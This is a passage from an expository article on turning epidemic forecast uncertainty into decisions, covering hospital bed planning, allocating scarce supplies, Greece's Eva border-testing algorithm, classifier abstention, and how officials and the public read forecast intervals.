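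|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 150 | 50% | 16.0 | 16.0 | 160 |
| Overconfident 0.9 quantile | 177 | 25% | 6.0 | 33.0 | 87 |
| True 0.9 quantile | 201 | 10% | 1.9 | 53.2 | 70 |

Overconfidence triples the number of missing beds and raises the cost by almost a quarter. Planning with the overconfident quantile still costs much less than planning with the point forecast, because it moves the plan toward the right number of beds.

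This forecaster's 95% intervals would contain about 70% of outcomes, somewhat fewer than the official influenza ensemble's 78% four weeks ahead in 2022–23. A hospital that knew the intervals were too narrow could plan for a higher stated quantile, but it would need the 0.993 quantile to reach 201 beds, and FluSight collects nothing above 0.99. Recalibrating the whole forecast is a better solution. The problem is worse when shortages are very expensive, because a cost ratio of 99 calls for the 0.99 quantile, and a few winters of data provide the least information about quantiles that extreme.

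The rule assumes that costs rise in proportion to the number of beds and that the hospital can't change its plan. If the hospital can call in extra staff at a day's notice, a shortage costs less, so it can plan for a lower quantile.

### Uncertainty as expected loss

Steyn, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A decision-theoretic framework for uncertainty quantification in epidemiological modelling*, use this reasoning to define uncertainty itself. The group, most of them at the University of Oxford, starts from a loss ℓ(a, z), the consequence of giving the estimate a when the true value is z. The best estimate is the one with the lowest expected loss under the fitted model, and that lowest expected loss is the uncertainty:

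h = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

If the loss is squared error, the best estimate is the mean, and its expected loss, h, is the variance. If the estimate is a whole distribution and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, h is the entropy. With the hospital's costs, the best estimate is the 0.9 quantile and h is 70 times the cost of one idle bed. Variance and entropy are therefore the right measures of uncertainty for some decisions but not others.

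Suppose Town A needs 100 beds in 95% of weeks and 200 in the other 5%, while Town B needs 200 beds in 95% of weeks and 100 in the other 5%. The two forecasts have the same variance, entropy and 98% interval (100 to 200). At the 9-to-1 cost ratio of a missing bed to an empty one, Town A should plan for 100 beds, at an expected cost of 9 × 100 × 0.05 = 45. Town B should plan for 200, at an expected cost of 100 × 0.05 = 5. A system that revealed next week's need would therefore save Town A nine times as much as Town B.

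Even for bell curves, where all these measures rise with the standard deviation, they change by different amounts. Halving the standard deviation cuts the variance by 75% and the expected bed cost by 50%, and it lowers the entropy by 0.69 whether the original standard deviation was 4 beds or 400.

Steyn and colleagues divide uncertainty according to which missing data someone could collect. The reducible part is the difference between h now and h after adding those data, and the rest is irreducible. Because the missing data are unknown, the researcher simulates them many times from a predictive model, refits the model each time and averages the results.

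Their simplest example is the share of a population that is infected. Suppose a survey tests 98 people and 9 are positive. If every prevalence was equally plausible beforehand, the estimate is 10%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. Testing another 100 people would on average halve the variance, leaving a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Half of the uncertainty, measured as variance, is therefore reducible with that survey, and a larger survey would remove more. The usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is instead based on what would remain with unlimited data. Steyn and colleagues argue that this is a poor standard for an epidemic, which happens only once.

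One study applied the method to COVID-19 in New Zealand in January and February 2023. It estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, with squared error as the loss. Adding wastewater samples to reported cases reduced the variance by 16.9% on average. The samples came from 41 of 60 days and covered between 31,000 and 3.6 million of the country's 5.15 million people. Sampling everyone's wastewater every day would reduce the variance by a further 14.6% on average. That would narrow an interval by only about 8%, so a health ministry could reasonably decide that the extra sampling isn't worth the cost.

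More data can also increase uncertainty. On January 31 the wastewater samples raised the variance by 12.6%, probably because they conflicted with the case counts. New data reduce uncertainty on average if the predictive model for the missing data makes the same assumptions as the fitted model. If researchers suspect that people who avoid testing have a different infection rate from those who get tested, they have to include this difference in the fitted model, because including it only in the simulated data can make uncertainty rise on average.

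The framework's main weakness is that it measures uncertainty only within the chosen model. In the hospital example, the overconfident forecaster would calculate an expected cost of 37, but the hospital would pay 87. An agency can use the definition to identify which uncertainty matters for its decision, but someone still has to check the model's coverage against outcomes, because a poor forecast makes the uncertainty estimate unreliable.

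### Sharing out a fixed supply

Sometimes the total supply is fixed and the decision is where to send it. Gerding and colleagues studied how to divide K units of a resource, such as ventilators, among several places. To minimize the expected unmet need, a planner should give each place the same probability of having enough, because otherwise moving a unit from a place with a higher probability to one with a lower probability would help. Each place therefore receives the same quantile of its own forecast, with the level chosen so that the allocations add up to K.

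One method scores a forecast by the unmet need that results from allocating supplies according to it, minus the unmet need that no allocation could have prevented. In a published example, 10 units are divided between two places whose forecasts are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4. The best allocation under these forecasts is 2 and 8, which gives each place an 86% chance of having enough. The actual needs are 1 and 10, so the second place is 2 units short. A shortage of 1 was unavoidable because the total need was 11, so the score is 1.

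Doubling both means would not change the allocation or the score, so the allocation score measures whether a forecaster gets the places right relative to each other. Overconfidence doesn't affect the score either if all the forecasts are bell curves that are too narrow by the same factor. Each place receives its median plus the same number of standard deviations, and halving all the standard deviations doubles that number, leaving the allocation unchanged. The same overconfidence raised the hospital's costs by almost a quarter when it had to choose its own number of beds.

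Gerding and colleagues applied the score to two-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 admissions from the American hub during the Omicron wave. They imagined 15,000 units for the 50 states and Washington D.C., one for each new admission on the target day. The table shows some of the forecasts for January 3, 2022. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Forecast | Allocation score (avoidable unmet need) | Mean WIS |
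|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| Equal supply per person, no forecast | 865 | – |
| Official ensemble | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of the ten models that day, but its allocation sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, which hurt its WIS, but their proportions across states were closer to correct.

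Over 13 weeks the two rankings were more alike, though the model with the best WIS came only fourth among the models on allocation. The official ensemble did best, with an average of 389 avoidable shortages. Sharing the supply by population gave 464, and no individual team's model did better.

This was a hypothetical exercise covering a single wave, and the results depend on the assumed supply. Forecasts matter most when the supply is close to the total need. With far too little, any allocation leaves a large shortage, and with plenty, nearly every place has enough. The teams also didn't know their forecasts would be scored this way. Gerding and colleagues suggest that a hub could announce the rule in advance and ask teams to submit allocations directly. When Response4Life distributed supplies in 2020, the calculation used only point forecasts.

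### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only about a sixth of arriving households for COVID-19. It used an algorithm called Eva to choose them at all 40 points of entry from early August until about the end of October. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2021, describe how it worked:

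1. Travellers filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva grouped them by country, and separated a region such as Madrid if its test results differed from those of the rest of the country.
2. It estimated each group's infection rate from about two weeks of test results.
3. It gave each group a score that rose with the estimated rate and with the uncertainty about it.
4. It used the scores to assign the tests available at each port. The results came back within 24 to 48 hours and fed into the next estimates.

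The uncertainty score was necessary because a system that tested only the groups with the highest known rates would soon have no recent data on the others. It could then miss a new outbreak in a country that had looked safe.

Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected, so the raw share of positives in a small group was almost useless. Eva instead moved each group's rate towards the average of all groups:

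estimate = (S × average rate + positives)/(S + tests)

where S determines how strongly the average counts. This is an empirical Bayes method, which means that it estimates the prior from the data. Suppose S is 300 and the average rate is 0.2%. A group with no positives in 20 tests gets an estimate of 0.19%, and a group with 6 positives in 3,000 tests gets 0.20%. The standard deviation is 0.24 percentage points for the first group and 0.08 for the second, so the first has a stronger claim to extra tests.

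The delay in test results created another problem, because the algorithm would keep sending tests to an uncertain group for two days before any results arrived. The team therefore updated the estimate after assigning each test, as if the expected result had already come back. For a group with an estimated rate of 0.2%, this adds 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative, which reduces the uncertainty without changing the estimate.

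In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have with the same number of tests, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's reported cases, deaths or test positivity. In October, when there were fewer travellers and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio to random testing fell to 1.36. The advantage of targeting would disappear if a country could test everyone.

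Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so the team estimated what random testing would have found by reweighting Eva's results. If Eva tested half of a group and random testing would have tested 17% of it, each infection Eva found in that group counts as 0.34. This method works only if every group has some chance of being tested, so the exploratory tests also made the evaluation possible. However, these comparisons don't show how many infections the exploratory tests helped to find. To measure that, the team would have to compare Eva with a version that ignored uncertainty.

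The country statistics may have given poor results partly because travellers to Greece differed from the people tested at home. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta suggest in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that the travellers were probably younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks. Privacy concerns also limited Eva's data, because the form left out potentially useful questions, such as those about occupation, that seemed too invasive.

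Eva's risk model was simpler than most models in earlier sections, and the team chose it partly for its simplicity. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, tried gradient-boosted trees on 67,154 test results from late August. They then added one invented positive case from one country and retrained the model. The average estimates for 11 countries changed by between −81% and +504%. The estimate that fell by 81% had been above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss new travel rules. This is strong evidence that the trees were too unstable for daily use with so few positives, but it doesn't show that they would have found fewer infections or that a more heavily smoothed version would have been as unstable.

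### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Eva tested the riskiest travellers because untested travellers could enter the country freely. *Adaptive targeted infectious disease testing* (Kasy and Teytelboym, 2020) considers officials who can also quarantine people without testing them. If wrongly releasing someone and wrongly quarantining someone are both worse than using a test, the best short-term policy is to test people with an intermediate probability of infection.

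Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a wrong release, 10 to a wrong quarantine and 1 to a test, and the test is always right. For a person with probability p of infection, the expected loss without a test is 100p for release and 10 × (1 − p) for quarantine. Testing has a lower expected loss than either when p is between 1% and 90%. People below that range can be released, and people above it quarantined, without a test.

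A classifier can follow the same logic by abstaining, which means passing a case to a person instead of labelling it. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) describes a loss of 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong one and α for abstaining. If the most likely label has probability p, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the model should abstain when p is below 1 − α. With α = 0.2, it labels only the cases where p is at least 0.8.

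For example, suppose a model gives its top label a probability of 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55 in four groups of 250 samples. If it labels all 1,000 samples, it makes about 238 errors. If it leaves the last two groups for review, it makes 50 errors, and counting each review as 0.2 errors brings the total to 150. A laboratory with time for only 250 reviews could review the last group alone, for a total of 175.

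The value of α has to include the reviewer's time, the delay and the reviewer's mistakes. It can rise during an epidemic, when the number of unusual cases may increase just as staff become scarce.

Abstention also depends on calibration. In the earlier study of antibiotic resistance, a score of 95% corresponded to a resistance rate of about 73%. A model with α = 0.2 would predict such a case itself, although the true expected loss of 0.27 is high enough that it should pass the case on. Abstention therefore gives little protection against confident errors, which are the most dangerous errors after a change in the data.

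The patient whose predictions vary most between models isn't always the one who most needs more tests. Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of a heart disease model on resampled data. One patient had an average predicted risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and another had 65% with 15.3 points. The researchers suggest collecting more information on the second. But if doctors treat everyone above 50% and the spread follows a bell curve, the first patient's risk has about a 26% chance of being below the threshold, compared with 16% for the second. The second patient's error could be larger, so the benefit of more tests depends on both the chance and the size of a mistake.

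### How officials use intervals

Officials often face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to order more tests. Christen, Ombajo and colleagues surveyed 143 people from 46 countries about COVID-19 and interviewed 13 for *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (2026). The interviewees found forecasts most useful for showing whether a threshold had been crossed. They often had trouble interpreting or applying statistical intervals in real time. Many preferred graphs, short briefings and comparisons of scenarios, with a modeller present to answer questions.

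Officials can use a full forecast distribution to decide directly whether to order supplies. If an order costs 1 and running out costs 10, ordering is worthwhile when the chance of running out exceeds 10%. Suppose a region runs out when it has more than 200 patients. With a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 40, as in the hospital example, the chance is 10.6%, so officials should order. With the overconfident standard deviation of 21, the chance is about 1%, so they wouldn't order. Reporting this probability would save officials from working it out from an interval, but it wouldn't correct the forecaster's overconfidence.

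Explicitly presenting uncertainty increased confidence in a forecast for 72% of respondents in high-income countries, but for only 34% in lower-middle-income countries and 23% (3 of 13) in low-income countries. Interviewees in poorer countries put more weight on who had made the forecast. The sample came largely from the researchers' networks, and people were recalling events from several years earlier. What they said they valued may also differ from what they did.

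Other evidence is also indirect. *Assessing the Use of Influenza Forecasts and Epidemiological Modeling* (Doms, Kramer and Shaman, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of only 39 American public health practitioners, of whom 64% knew that influenza forecasts existed and 46% used models in their work. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares the agency's scenarios with the actual season. For COVID-19, the two scenarios peaked at 7.2 to 9.7 and 4.2 to 5.8 hospitalizations per 100,000 people, and the observed peak was 4.2 or 5.5, depending on the surveillance system. CDC calls these ranges useful for decision-makers, but the evaluation doesn't describe any decision that relied on them.

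The clearest example of officials acting on intervals comes from Greece. Some of the team's collaborators at first thought that testing groups with moderate infection rates was a waste. Charts on the officials' dashboards showed that a group with a wide interval could turn out to be risky. Bastani and colleagues report that this helped them explain the need for the extra tests, though this is the developers' own account. When the team designed the network of laboratories, policymakers were reluctant or unable to weigh infections against money, so the team showed them several designs, with the expected number of infections found under each, and let them choose.

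Experiments show that how a forecast is drawn can change how the public reads it. Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, ran two online experiments with 2,549 people in total. In the first, 1,200 Californians rated their risk on a seven-point scale before and after seeing one of 16 charts of the same death data. Charts of cumulative deaths raised the ratings, while charts of weekly deaths, which were falling, had little effect overall. Average ratings rose by 0.13 points with no forecast and by 0.09 with a 95% interval, but by only 0.03 with a 50% interval. On the weekly charts, the 50% interval lowered ratings.

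These differences are small, and a higher rating isn't necessarily a more accurate one. A 50% interval looks narrow because it leaves out half the probability, so some readers may have taken it for a confident forecast. Padilla and colleagues also cite studies in which published researchers misinterpreted confidence intervals, and others in which people took the widening cone on a hurricane map to mean that the storm was growing.

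There is therefore little public health evidence on whether intervals lead to better decisions, the question that matters most for hospitals. Christen and colleagues relied on recollections, and Padilla and colleagues measured perceived risk among the public. A more direct test would be to give officials the same forecast with and without an interval during a preparedness exercise, then compare the number of beds they order with the number they turn out to need.
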